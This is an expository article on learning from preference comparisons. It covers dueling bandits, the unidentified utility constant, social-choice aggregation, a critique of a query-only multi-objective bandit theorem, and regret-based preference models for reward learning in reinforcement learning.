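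The condition $f \leq g$ is also strict, because it has to hold for every possible reward function. Comparisons fail it for the decision to buy even if nearly everyone who opens the site would gain from a hotel stay. Always recommending a booking might work well for such a site, but the reason to do so would come from knowledge of its customers, because the comparisons don't show whether they would gain.

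### Why dueling bandits can find the best arm

A dueling bandit is a bandit problem in which the learner selects two arms in each round and observes only which one the user prefers. The booking site, for example, shows Ana two hotels and records her choice. The site can learn which hotel is best without ever receiving a numerical score.

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) says that one arm beats another if it wins their comparison more than half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the arm with the higher utility beats the other, and adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change that. The best arm is the one that beats all the rest, so the learner only needs to find out which win rates are above one half.

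A few dozen comparisons can be enough to show which of two options is preferred. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the 95% margin around an observed win rate after $n$ comparisons is $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$. If the Garden wins 73% of its comparisons with the Station, the margin excludes one half after about 35 of them. Win rates closer to one half require many more comparisons.

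Regret can also be defined without utilities. In the usual definition, each arm's shortfall is the probability that the best arm beats it, minus one half, and the regret in a round is the average shortfall of the two arms compared. The Station's shortfall is 0.23, so comparing it with the Garden adds 0.115 to the regret. Comparing the Garden with itself adds none. Once a learner in this model has finished exploring, it commits to an arm by comparing that arm with itself.

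Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, measure regret in utility instead. Their system earns the average utility of the two arms it shows, but never observes it. If $u^*$ is the utility of the best arm, the expected regret from showing $x$ and $y$ is

$$u^* - \frac{u_x + u_y}{2}$$

The weights are 1, −½ and −½, which add up to zero, so shifting every utility by the same amount changes neither the answers nor the regret. A learner can therefore reduce this regret without knowing the level.

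The Doubler algorithm makes the role of the constant easy to see. It runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, which expects numerical rewards, and gives it the results of comparisons instead. The bandit algorithm picks the right-hand arm and receives 1 if the user prefers it to the left-hand arm and 0 otherwise. The left-hand arm is drawn from a mix of arms that stays fixed for a whole phase.

Ailon and colleagues assume utilities between 0 and 1 and a linear rule in which the user picks $y$ over $x$ with probability $(1 + u_y - u_x)/2$. If the left-hand mix has an average utility of $m$, the expected reward for showing $y$ on the right is

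$$\frac{1 - m}{2} + \frac{u_y}{2}$$

Within a phase, the ordinary algorithm works with half of each right-hand arm's true utility plus the same constant, $(1-m)/2$, so the best arm stays the same. Each phase is twice as long as the last, and the new left-hand mix copies the right-hand arms from the previous phase, so both sides improve. If the ordinary algorithm's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, Doubler's grows at most with the square of that logarithm. The main proofs assume the linear rule, so they don't directly cover a user whose choices follow the logistic curve.

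Dueling bandits do need a best arm to exist. Busa-Fekete and colleagues warn that win rates can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Many algorithms therefore assume a Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) shows that this assumption is enough for regret to grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, even if the other arms form cycles among themselves. Its algorithm also achieves the best possible constant factor in the long run.

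*Dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (2016) is closer to the hotel site. Each arm has known features, and the user has a hidden preference vector. The paper uses weak regret, which counts only the better of the two arms on offer, and gives an algorithm whose expected total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds it runs. This is compatible with the failure that Cao and colleagues prove for a very similar setting, because their users rank objectives instead of comparing the arms themselves.

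All of these guarantees are about the best arm on the list. If every hotel is worse for Ana than staying at home, a dueling bandit will still learn to recommend the least bad hotel, and its regret will be low.

### Several people, several constants

Suppose Ana and her friend Ben are choosing a hotel together. The site learns each person's utilities from their own comparisons, so it has two unknown constants instead of one.

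| | Garden Hotel | Station Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | 6 | 8 |
| **Worst-off person** | 2 | 1 |

The Station has the higher total, but the Garden is better for whoever is worse off. Ana's answers are also consistent with both of her utilities being 10 higher. The totals would then be 16 and 18, so the Station would still lead by 2. But Ben would be worse off than Ana in both hotels, with 4 at the Garden and 7 at the Station, so the worst-off rule would switch to the Station.

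When each person's utility has its own constant, the weight-sum test has to hold for each person. The total passes because each person's utility has a weight of 1 whichever hotel they choose. The worst-off rule isn't a weighted sum, and it requires the site to know whether Ana is better off than Ben, which their separate choices don't show.

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove a stronger result. They imagine a planner who ranks states of society using everyone's utilities, and they require the ranking to stay the same when each person's utilities gain a separate constant and everyone's are multiplied by a common positive number. They add three other conditions:

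- The ranking of two states depends only on people's utilities in those two states.
- A state is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- Swapping people's names makes no difference.

Ranking by total utility is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

The main step in the proof is to show that two states with equal totals must tie. For example, suppose two people have utilities of (2, 4) in one state and (1, 5) in the other. Subtracting 1 from the first person's utility and 4 from the second's in both states leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1). This can't change the ranking, because it only changes each person's constant. The remaining lists differ only in which person has which number, so the planner must be indifferent. The same subtraction and reordering work for any number of people.

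D'Aspremont and Gevers also analyse leximin, which ranks states by the worst-off person and breaks ties with the next worst-off. Leximin violates the condition about separate constants, but its ranking stays the same when the same order-preserving change is applied to everyone's utilities, whereas the ranking by total can change. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on which comparisons between people the planner can make.

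The planner can rely on the total only if everyone's utilities have the same unit. The Bradley–Terry model uses each person's noise as the unit, and Xing's sixfold variation between evaluators suggests that these units can differ a lot. If one of Ana's units is worth four of Ben's, her loss of 1 at the Station outweighs his gain of 3, and the Garden has the higher total. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that when the planner knows neither the constants nor the units, only dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, satisfies the first two conditions in the list. This is a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem.

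The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes other rules that depend on the level. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to people at low levels, for example by adding up the square roots of their utilities. For the table above, this sum is 3.41 for the Garden and 3.65 for the Station, but lowering both of Ana's utilities by 1 changes the sums to 3 and 2.65, which puts the Garden ahead. A head-count rule minimises the number of people below zero, so it depends on where zero is for each person.

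Pooling people's answers causes a different problem. Language model developers often combine comparisons from many annotators without modelling each person separately. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that pooled comparisons generally can't show which of two responses has the higher average utility unless choice probabilities are linear in the utility gap.

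For example, suppose a third of travellers prefer the Garden by 4 units and the rest prefer the Station by 1.05. Under the logistic curve, each hotel wins half of the pooled comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But the Garden's average utility is 0.63 higher. Knowing everyone's level wouldn't help, because pooling hides the sizes of the gaps.

Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator, instead of one, can identify the mix of preferences in a population under mild structural conditions. They conclude that developers could then optimise any measure of welfare, including egalitarian ones. But the models behind the result resemble one in which utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, with no constant added. Leaving out the constant fixes the level by assumption, as with Ana's weights on price and cleanliness. If annotators had their own constants,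 extra comparisons wouldn't reveal them, and a rule that depends on who is worst off could still pick the wrong response.

Even a ranking by total utility can depend on the missing level when the options contain different numbers of people. Ten people with a utility of 5 each have a total of 50, while a hundred people with 0.4 each have a total of 40, so the smaller population ranks higher. Adding 0.2 to everyone's utility changes the totals to 52 and 60, which reverses the ranking. The weights sum to 10 for the smaller population and 100 for the larger, so any shift changes the larger population's total ten times as much, and a small shift can be enough to change the decision.

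The missing level matters in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that ranking by total utility leads to the "repugnant conclusion" that a huge population with lives barely above zero can be better than a smaller one whose members are very well off. Critical-level utilitarianism tries to avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount $c$ from each person's utility before adding up, so anyone who uses it has to decide what level of welfare makes an extra life count as an improvement.

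Ranking by average utility avoids the problem when everyone has the same unknown constant, because the weights sum to 1 for any population size. If each person has a separate constant, this method fails when the two outcomes contain different people, because their constants no longer cancel.

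## What does the proof that query-only learning fails in bandits show?

Requests like "cheap and clean" leave a constant in Ana's weights undetermined, and by the weight-sum test, that constant can change which hotel is best. Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem about regret in a paper they presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026. They conclude that optimal decisions are impossible with query-only learning. Their main example is sound, but the theorem as worded also covers cases in which a query-only learner does well. The failure disappears if the site asks a different kind of question.

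### The model

There are $K$ arms, $N$ users and $D$ objectives. In each round, a user makes a request and the site picks an arm from those available. The site then observes the arm's score on every objective and a number measuring how much the user enjoyed the arm.

Both the scores and the user's weights vary from round to round. Arm $i$'s scores lie between 0 and 1 and have an unknown mean $\mu_i$. The user's weights lie between 0 and a limit $B$ and have an unknown mean $\bar c$. Cao and colleagues assume that the two vary independently, so the expected utility of arm $i$ is the inner product of the two means:

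$$\langle \bar c, \mu_i \rangle = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \bar c(d)\,\mu_i(d)$$

Regret is the total over all users and rounds.

The same team, Cao, Shi and Shroff, had already studied this kind of bandit without the requests in *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms Under Preference-Centric Customization*. There, the learner infers the weights from utility feedback, a number measuring how much the user enjoyed the arm. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes an even earlier multi-objective bandit algorithm, interactive Thompson sampling (2017), which queries users with linear utilities while it explores the arms. In the 2026 model, the user instead volunteers a list of some objectives in order of importance before each selection, and the Plackett–Luce model with weights $\bar c$ gives the probability of each list.

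A query-only learner estimates the user's weights from these lists without using the utility feedback. It can still observe the hotels' scores, so the weights may be the only unknown.

### What the requests can teach

Lemma 1 is the precise statement of the square-root rate at which requests reveal the centred preference vector $\bar c^0$. With high probability, the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat c_t$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

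$$\|\hat c_t - \bar c^0\|_2 \;\leq\; C_1 D \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{\bar m_t\, t}}$$

Here $\bar m_t$ is the average number of objectives per request, so $\bar m_t\, t$ is the total number of priorities the user has named.

The proof compares the slope of the log-likelihood with its curvature. At the true vector, the slope is pure noise, and its size grows roughly as $\sqrt{\bar m_t\, t}$. The curvature grows in proportion to $\bar m_t\, t$ in every direction except the all-ones direction, where it is zero. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives the square-root rate.

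The bound's constants are very loose. With two objectives and weights up to 0.6, the appendix's version of the bound falls below 0.1 only after more than a billion requests that name one objective each. By comparison, if the two weights differ by 0.2, the usual standard-error formula gives a typical error of about 0.045 after a thousand requests. The count of priorities is also slightly too high, because the other items in a complete ranking determine the last one. With two objectives, for example, naming both reveals no more than naming the first.

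### Two users who make the same requests

Theorem 1 applies to environments with at least two objectives and at least two Pareto-optimal arms whose scores differ. An arm is Pareto-optimal if no other arm is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Cao and colleagues claim that for any algorithm that learns preferences only from requests, there are preference vectors for which regret is $\Omega(T)$, meaning it grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds $T$.

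The proof uses two arms and two users. If the objectives are price and cleanliness, the arms could be the Palace, which is expensive but spotless, and the Inn, which is fairly good on both. We'll call the users Carla and Dan.

| | Weights (price, cleanliness) | Palace (0, 1) | Inn (0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.1, 0.3 | **0.30** | 0.28 |
| Dan | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.70** |

Carla should stay at the Palace and Dan at the Inn. But each of Dan's weights is 0.3 higher than Carla's, so both have the centred vector (−0.1, 0.1), and both name cleanliness first with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.2})$, or about 0.55. If we add $a$ to both of Carla's weights, the Palace's utility rises by $a$ and the Inn's by $1.4a$. The Palace's lead becomes $0.02 - 0.4a$, so the Inn is better once $a$ exceeds 0.05.

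Suppose an algorithm has sublinear regret for Carla, so that her average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Each night at the Inn adds 0.02 to her regret, so the algorithm can send her there in only a vanishing share of rounds. Dan's requests have the same distribution as Carla's, and the hotels' scores carry no information about who is staying. The algorithm therefore sends Dan to the Inn just as rarely. He spends almost every night at the Palace, and his regret grows linearly.

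The last line of the published proof has an error. It counts a loss of 1 for each night Dan spends at the Palace, but the loss is $0.70 - 0.60 = 0.10$. His regret is therefore about $0.1T$ instead of $T$, but it is still linear in $T$.

The example also gives a bound for every query-only algorithm, without assuming that the algorithm works for Carla. If the algorithm books the Inn in a fraction $p$ of rounds, Carla's expected regret is $0.02pT$ and Dan's is $0.1(1-p)T$. The larger of the two is smallest at $p = 5/6$, where both equal $T/60$, so at least one of Carla and Dan has expected regret of $T/60$ or more.

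Linear regret can still be small. At $p = 5/6$, Carla loses about 6% of the utility she could have had, and Dan loses about 2%.

### When do requests fail to settle the choice?

Suppose we replace the Inn with a Hostel that is very cheap and very dirty, with scores (1, 0). The Palace and the Hostel are both Pareto-optimal and their scores differ, so this pair meets the conditions of Theorem 1. But both hotels have a total score of 1, so adding the same constant to each weight raises both utilities equally. The Palace is better for anyone who gives cleanliness more weight than price.

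A query-only learner can handle this pair by booking the Palace if the user has named cleanliness first more often than price, and the Hostel otherwise. By Hoeffding's inequality, the total expected regret for Carla or Dan stays below about 41, however many rounds there are. If the user's weights are closer together, the site takes longer to learn which is larger, but each mistake adds less regret. The worst-case regret over all users grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The theorem is therefore false if we read it as a claim about every environment that meets its conditions, although the proof does establish linear regret in one environment.

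In their discussion of the theorem, Cao and colleagues give a better condition, that the arms' total scores differ. This is enough for two Pareto-optimal arms, because some user always slightly prefers the arm with the smaller total, and adding a large enough constant to her weights puts the other arm ahead.

With three arms, different totals may not be enough to make query-only learning fail. Suppose the site offers the Palace, the Hostel and a mediocre Motel with scores (0.4, 0.4). All three are Pareto-optimal, and the Motel's total is 0.8 instead of 1. But the Motel is worth at most 0.8 times the larger of the user's two weights, while the better of the other hotels is worth the full larger weight. The Motel is therefore never the best choice, and its different total does no harm. For learning to fail, the totals must differ between arms that could each be best for users who make the same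 requests.

Theorem 1 is also a worst-case result. It guarantees that the learner fails for some users, but the limits on the weights can settle the choice for others. Suppose the site offers the Palace and the Inn, and all weights are known to lie between 0 and 1. The Inn is better for anyone who cares at least as much about price as about cleanliness. The Palace is better for anyone whose weight on cleanliness exceeds her weight on price by more than 4/7, or about 0.57. If users' weights were spread evenly over the allowed range, unlimited requests would settle the choice for about 59% of them. Carla and Dan, whose weights on cleanliness are 0.2 above their weights on price, are among the other 41%.

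### Asking about hotels instead

The site could show Carla and Dan the two hotels and ask which they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Carla picks the Palace with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.02})$, or about 0.505, and Dan with probability $1/(1+e^{0.10})$, or about 0.475. These answers are still choices without numbers, but enough of them can tell the two users apart, which no number of requests could do. Doing so with a 2.5% chance of error for each user would take about 4,300 comparisons because the utilities are so close.

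A comparison can even be combined with the requests to find all the weights. Carla's requests reveal that her weight on cleanliness is 0.2 above her weight on price. Her comparisons reveal that the Palace is worth 0.02 more than the Inn. If we write $c_1$ for price and $c_2$ for cleanliness, this gives

$$c_2 - c_1 = 0.2, \qquad 0.3\,c_2 - 0.7\,c_1 = 0.02$$

The only solution is $c_1 = 0.1$ and $c_2 = 0.3$. This assumes the noise is the same size in both kinds of answer, which might not be true of someone who types requests carelessly but compares hotels carefully.

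The constant that comparisons still leave undetermined is added to every hotel's utility, not to every weight. In the model of *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), neither the answers nor the regret depends on that constant. But adding 0.3 to both of Carla's weights raises the Palace's utility by 0.3 and the Inn's by 0.42, which changes the gap between them and therefore her answers.

A large literature relies on this. In contextual dueling bandits, the options have known features, and papers usually assume that utility is a weighted sum of them. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) traces this assumption through a series of papers from 2021 onwards. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) proves regret of roughly $d\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds for a version that learns its features with a neural network, where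 $d$ is the number of features. Increasing the number of rounds from ten thousand to a million would multiply such a bound by about 10 and linear regret by 100.

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest contrast to Theorem 1. Its users also have a hidden preference vector over $k$ objectives and never report a number, but they compare whole policies instead of ranking the objectives. A user picks the better policy, or answers "indistinguishable" if the two are within a small margin $\epsilon$. The algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy using on the order of $k \log(k/\epsilon)$ comparisons.

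It does this using a "do nothing" policy, which scores zero on every objective. With this method, the site would offer Carla a choice between the Inn for certain and a gamble that gives her the Palace with probability $q$ and nothing otherwise. It would adjust $q$ until she was indifferent, at $q = 0.28/0.30 \approx 0.93$. Since the Inn is worth $0.7(c_1 + c_2)$ and the Palace is worth $c_2$, the site could then infer that her weight on cleanliness is three times her weight on price. This ratio is enough to find her best hotel, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which hotel ranks first.

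Shao and colleagues suggest that the same method could find someone's ideal coffee beans, with diluting the coffee as the equivalent of doing nothing. The method requires that doing nothing really is worth zero. Its guarantee is also weaker than you might expect from the small number of comparisons, because the possible loss shrinks only with the cube root of $\epsilon$ and, in the main version, includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

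### Which comparisons reveal the weights?

Comparing options doesn't always work either. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies when a learner can recover the weights in a linear utility function. It separates this from the easier goal of predicting which of two options a person prefers.

Without noise, the site cannot learn the weights from some data. Suppose every pair it shows has one hotel that is both cheaper and cleaner. Everyone with positive weights gives the same answers, so the site again cannot tell Carla and Dan apart. It could still predict their answers to more questions of this kind, but not to questions where one hotel is cheaper and the other is cleaner.

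Noise with a known shape helps because it reveals the size of the utility gap, so even a one-sided pair gives information about the user's weights. Ge and colleagues extend an earlier result to a wider class of noise models and show that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the pairs differ in enough directions.

This condition also covers the missing constant. If two hotels' scores differ by $\Delta$, adding $a$ to every weight changes their utility gap by $a \sum_d \Delta(d)$. Comparing only hotels with equal total scores, such as the Palace and the Hostel, would therefore never reveal the constant, but comparing the Palace with the Inn does, because their totals differ by 0.4.

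Choosing the questions makes learning much faster. With noise-free answers, comparing the Palace with the Inn tests whether price gets more than 30% of the total weight. Price gets 25% of Carla's weight and 40% of Dan's, so one answer tells them apart. Ge and colleagues' active algorithm works like a binary search, picking each question to cut the remaining range of weights roughly in half. With $m$ objectives and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $m \log(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon)$ questions. For noisy answers, they repeat each question and take the majority answer, which requires many repetitions when the user is nearly indifferent. With two objectives, logistic noise and a permitted error of 0.1, their bound contains a factor of about 1,600.

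These results assume that the weights sum to 1. Without noise, the assumption loses no generality, because dividing all the weights by their sum leaves every answer unchanged. With Bradley–Terry noise of a fixed size, it excludes some users, such as Carla, whose weights sum to 0.4. Dan's sum to 1. A site that assumed everyone's weights sum to 1 could combine this with the difference of 0.2 between the weights, inferred from the users' requests, and conclude that both users have weights of 0.4 and 0.6. That would be correct for Dan, but the site would send Carla to the wrong hotel every night.

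### Reading the same requests differently

The failure also depends on how weights turn into requests. In Cao and colleagues' model, the chance of naming an objective first is proportional to $e^{c}$, where $c$ is its weight. Suppose it were proportional to the weight itself:

$$P(\text{name objective } i \text{ first}) = \frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k}$$

Carla would then name cleanliness first with probability $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$, and Dan with probability $0.6/1 = 0.60$, so the site could use their requests to tell them apart. Multiplying all the weights by the same number would not change these probabilities, so the site could learn everything about the weights except their scale. Changing the scale multiplies every hotel's utility by the same factor, so the site could still pick the best hotel.

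Neither reading is clearly more plausible. Under the exponential model, Ana would name breakfast first about 7% of the time even though she gives it a weight of zero, while under the proportional model she would never mention it. But the proportional model also implies that someone who cares ten times as much about everything is no more consistent in her requests.

We can't tell from the requests alone which of the two models is correct. Both are Plackett–Luce models, and they differ only in whether an objective's strength is $e^{c}$ or $c$. We can infer the ratios between strengths from rankings, but both models can produce the same ratios from different weights, except for extreme ratios that the limit $B$ would exclude.

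Choosing the proportional model therefore gives the site a definite answer without giving it any more evidence. Suppose the exponential model is true but the site uses the proportional one. It sees Carla and Dan each name cleanliness first 55% of the time and infers that price has 45% of the total weight. That is above the 30% at which the Inn becomes better, so the site books the Inn for both. Carla again has linear regret, this time because of a modelling assumption that no number of requests could have corrected.

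### No query-only learner in the experiments

Cao and colleagues compare their algorithm, which combines queries with utility feedback, against seven baselines. Two give every objective equal weight, and two look for Pareto-optimal arms without learning what the user prefers. The other three learn preferences from utility feedback, and one of these also uses like-or-dislike answers about keywords. None learns from queries alone, so only the proof supports Theorem 1, and the experiments don't measure how much a query-only learner would lose.

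The loss would depend on how the learner filled in the missing constant. Using the centred vector directly as weights would be a poor choice, because it gives a negative weight to every objective that matters less than average. Ana's centred weight on location is −0.5, so if the Garden Hotel's location score rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the site would lower its estimate of her utility by 0.4, when her true utility would rise by 0.4.

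Guessing a typical value for the user's average weight and adding it back could work much better. In the paper's synthetic data, there are 20 objectives, and both the users' mean weights and the arms' mean scores are random numbers between 0 and 5. If these numbers are uniformly distributed, a user's average weight is typically within about 0.32 of 2.5. Two arms typically differ by about 9 in total score, so a learner that guessed 2.5 would misjudge the utility gap between them by about 3, while the gap is typically about 26.

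A query-only learner with this guess and accurate estimates of the centred weights would therefore pick a good arm for most users. Its regret could still grow linearly for some of them, but probably at a low rate. With real customers, the rate would depend on how much their average weights differ from the site's guess and how often the best hotels differ in total score.

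## What does the missing level do when decisions unfold over time?

Each round of a bandit problem is a single step, whichever hotel the site recommends. In many other tasks, the decision-maker's actions determine the number of steps. Adding a constant to the reward for every step then changes the value of a long plan more than the value of a short one. This can change which plan is best, even when people have compared the behaviour itself instead of ranking objectives.

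### Opposite behaviour from the same answers

Suppose Ana's hotel has a robot that carries suitcases to guests' rooms. Each step has a reward of −1 in a corridor and −2 in the crowded lobby, and the task ends when the robot reaches the room. The designers don't know these numbers, so they show people pairs of short clips and ask which clip they prefer. Each clip is a segment, a run of consecutive states and actions.

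*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way of learning from such answers. It assumes that people judge a segment $\sigma$ by its partial return, the sum of its rewards, and uses partial returns as the utilities in the Bradley–Terry model. The two segments normally have the same number of steps. Three corridor steps have a partial return of −3 and three lobby steps have −6, so under this model people prefer the corridor with probability 0.95. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the partial returns become 3 and 0, but the gap is still 3. In general, adding $c$ per step adds $cn$ to the partial returns of both $n$-step segments, which cancels when we take their difference.

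Adding 2 to the reward for each corridor step changes the best behaviour. With the original reward of −1 per step, a five-step delivery has a return of −5 and any detour lowers it, so the robot should hurry. With 2 added, each step earns 1. The five-step delivery then has a return of 5, but wandering for 100 steps has a return of 100, so the robot does best by never arriving.

Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step can instead make the agent end the episode too soon. Knox and colleagues use a task in which a van receives a reward of 50 for reaching its destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Either event ends the episode, and an ordinary step on a plain road has a reward of −1. If the destination is 20 steps away and a sheep is 2 steps away, the returns are 31 and −51. Subtracting 5 from every step changes them to −69 and −61, so hitting the sheep becomes the better plan.

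Knox and colleagues call a task variable-horizon if trajectories from the same state can have different lengths. A plan's weights in the weight-sum test add up to its number of steps, so plans of different lengths fail the test. Knox and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that the partial-return model is not identifiable in these tasks, meaning that even unlimited comparisons do not always lead to a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

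### Where the constant does no harm

If every episode lasts exactly $H$ steps, adding $c$ to each reward changes every return by $cH$ and does not change the ranking of policies. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of $\gamma$, the same change adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every policy's return, which is 20 when $c = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

Discounting doesn't help if the agent can end the task, because a plan that ends after $L$ steps gains only $c(1-\gamma^L)/(1-\gamma)$. When the corridor reward is 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a five-step delivery is worth about 4.1, but wandering forever is worth 10.

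Researchers have often avoided the problem by making every episode the same length. Knox and colleagues cite *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper by Christiano and colleagues that did this and acknowledged that a shift leaves the comparisons unchanged. With a fixed length, a robot that arrives early spends the remaining steps in the room, and those steps still count towards the return. Adding a constant to each step's reward therefore affects fast and slow deliveries equally.

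A program can also normalise the learned rewards by subtracting their mean, which sets the level by convention. If corridor and lobby steps are equally common in the data, their mean reward is −1.5, so the normalised reward for a corridor step is 0.5. In a task without a fixed length, the robot would again wander the corridor forever.

Comparing segments of different lengths reveals the constant. People prefer three corridor steps to five with probability 0.88 under the original rewards, but only 0.12 after we add 2 per step. Adding $c$ per step changes the gap in total reward between segments of $n_1$ and $n_2$ steps by $c(n_1 - n_2)$, so a learner can solve for $c$. Complete trajectories can also differ in length in variable-horizon tasks, which is why Skalse and colleagues' guarantee for complete trajectories can hold there. But people have to judge the shorter clip as if nothing happened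 afterwards, rather than imagine the robot continuing down the corridor.

### A preference model based on regret

The partial-return model has another weakness. Suppose the robot is five corridor steps from the room. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the room and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people are indifferent between them, which seems unlikely.

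Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which here means how much return its actions lose compared with optimal behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return available from state $s$. When the outcome of each action is certain and there is no discounting,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

The robot's starting state has a value of −5. Two steps towards the room lead to a state worth −3, so the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. Two steps away lead to a state worth −7, so the regret is 4. Putting these regrets into the logistic curve gives a probability of 0.98 that people prefer the first clip. When outcomes are uncertain, the model compares the expected value of each action with that of the best action, so the best action has no regret even if its result is unlucky.

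Adding a constant to every reward can change these answers, even for segments of equal length. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the robot is one step from the room. With the original rewards, entering has no regret and turning back has a regret of 1.71, so the model predicts that people prefer entering with probability 0.85. If we add 2 to the reward at each step, wandering forever is worth 10 and entering is worth 1. Entering now has a regret of 9, and the model predicts that people almost never prefer it.

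Knox and colleagues prove that this model is identifiable. They assume that:

- People prefer the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and choose equally often between segments with the same regret.
- The data contain every pair of segments of a given length infinitely often.
- The learner can consider every possible reward function and discount factor.

The best-fitting reward function then reproduces every answer probability, so it ranks the segments in the same order as the true reward function. The top-ranked segments have zero regret and contain only optimal actions. Together they show which actions are optimal in each state, which determines the optimal policies. The proof works with or without noise in the answers.

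The crucial assumption is that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Their answers show that the robot should finish because the people giving them already know it should. If they misjudge the best route, the learner will learn the same mistake.

The theorem also guarantees only the optimal policies, which different reward functions can share. Suppose we add a bonus of 10 for arriving at the room. Every state before arrival becomes worth 10 more, but the regret of every segment stays the same. A delivery from five steps away could therefore be worth −5 or 5. We can learn from people's answers how the robot should make a delivery, but not whether the hotel should send it.

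### How people judged the delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants learned the van's task by playing it, with rewards described as dollar amounts, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

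They used cross-entropy loss to measure how well each model predicted answers that they had not used to fit it. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last column converts each loss into a geometric mean. Regret predicts the answers better than partial return does, but neither predicts them very well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people's answers depended on how much each segment improved or worsened the van's position, which the partial-return model leaves out.

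The researchers then used the answers to train policies. Both models always led to near-optimal behaviour with about 180 or more comparisons, but the regret model did so more often with about 18 to 91. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the partial-return model. Without that batch, its policies were worse than choosing actions at random.

This is good evidence that people consider where a segment leads, but it comes from one small task whose rewards the participants had been taught. People may be much worse at telling which actions are optimal in an unfamiliar task.

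### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge segments by regret, a program that assumes they use partial return fits the wrong model. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) show that such a program learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function, which gives each action's expected return minus that of the best action in the same state. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. For the robot, without discounting, a step towards the room has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2.

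Using the exact advantages as rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because no policy can earn more than 0 in total and a policy earns 0 by always taking the best action. But the program fits the advantages by comparing sums over equal-length segments, so the fitted advantages can all be too high or too low by the same constant.

This error doesn't matter if the agent picks the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, but it can matter a great deal if the agent treats the advantages as rewards to accumulate. Suppose every learned advantage is 1.5 too high. A step towards the room then earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5, so the robot gains 1 each time it goes back and forth and can keep accumulating reward without finishing.

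Knox and colleagues state this as a rule about loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. In an undiscounted task with predictable outcomes, the agent avoids finishing if its best loop has a positive total and finishes if every loop has a negative total. Going back and forth has a positive total only when the constant exceeds 1, so the robot can tolerate some positive error. A robot that is supposed to patrol forever can't tolerate any negative error, because its best loop has a true total of 0 and any negative constant makes quitting look better.

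The researchers recommend that when a task ends early in a clip, designers gathering data continue the clip in an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave and where every reward is 0. A three-step clip might then contain one step into the room followed by two steps with no reward. People who compare it with a clip of three corridor steps are in effect comparing segments of different lengths. A constant added to the reward for each ordinary step counts once in the first clip and three times in the second, so the comparison reveals the constant.

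In 30 randomly generated grid worlds, this change greatly improved the agents that used the learned advantages as rewards and made no noticeable difference to agents that picked the action with the highest advantage. A figure caption in the paper attributes the improvement to the wrong method, but the main text agrees with the theory. The highest learned advantage in each state moved closer to 0 but did not reach it, so Knox and colleagues warn that a bias towards or away from finishing often remains.

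They also point out that developers usually fine-tune chatbots as if each reply were a complete task, even though conversations have many turns. This is equivalent to picking the reply with the highest advantage, so adding a constant to every reply's score does no harm. The constant would matter if developers added up scores over conversations of different lengths.

### Rewards for every state and action

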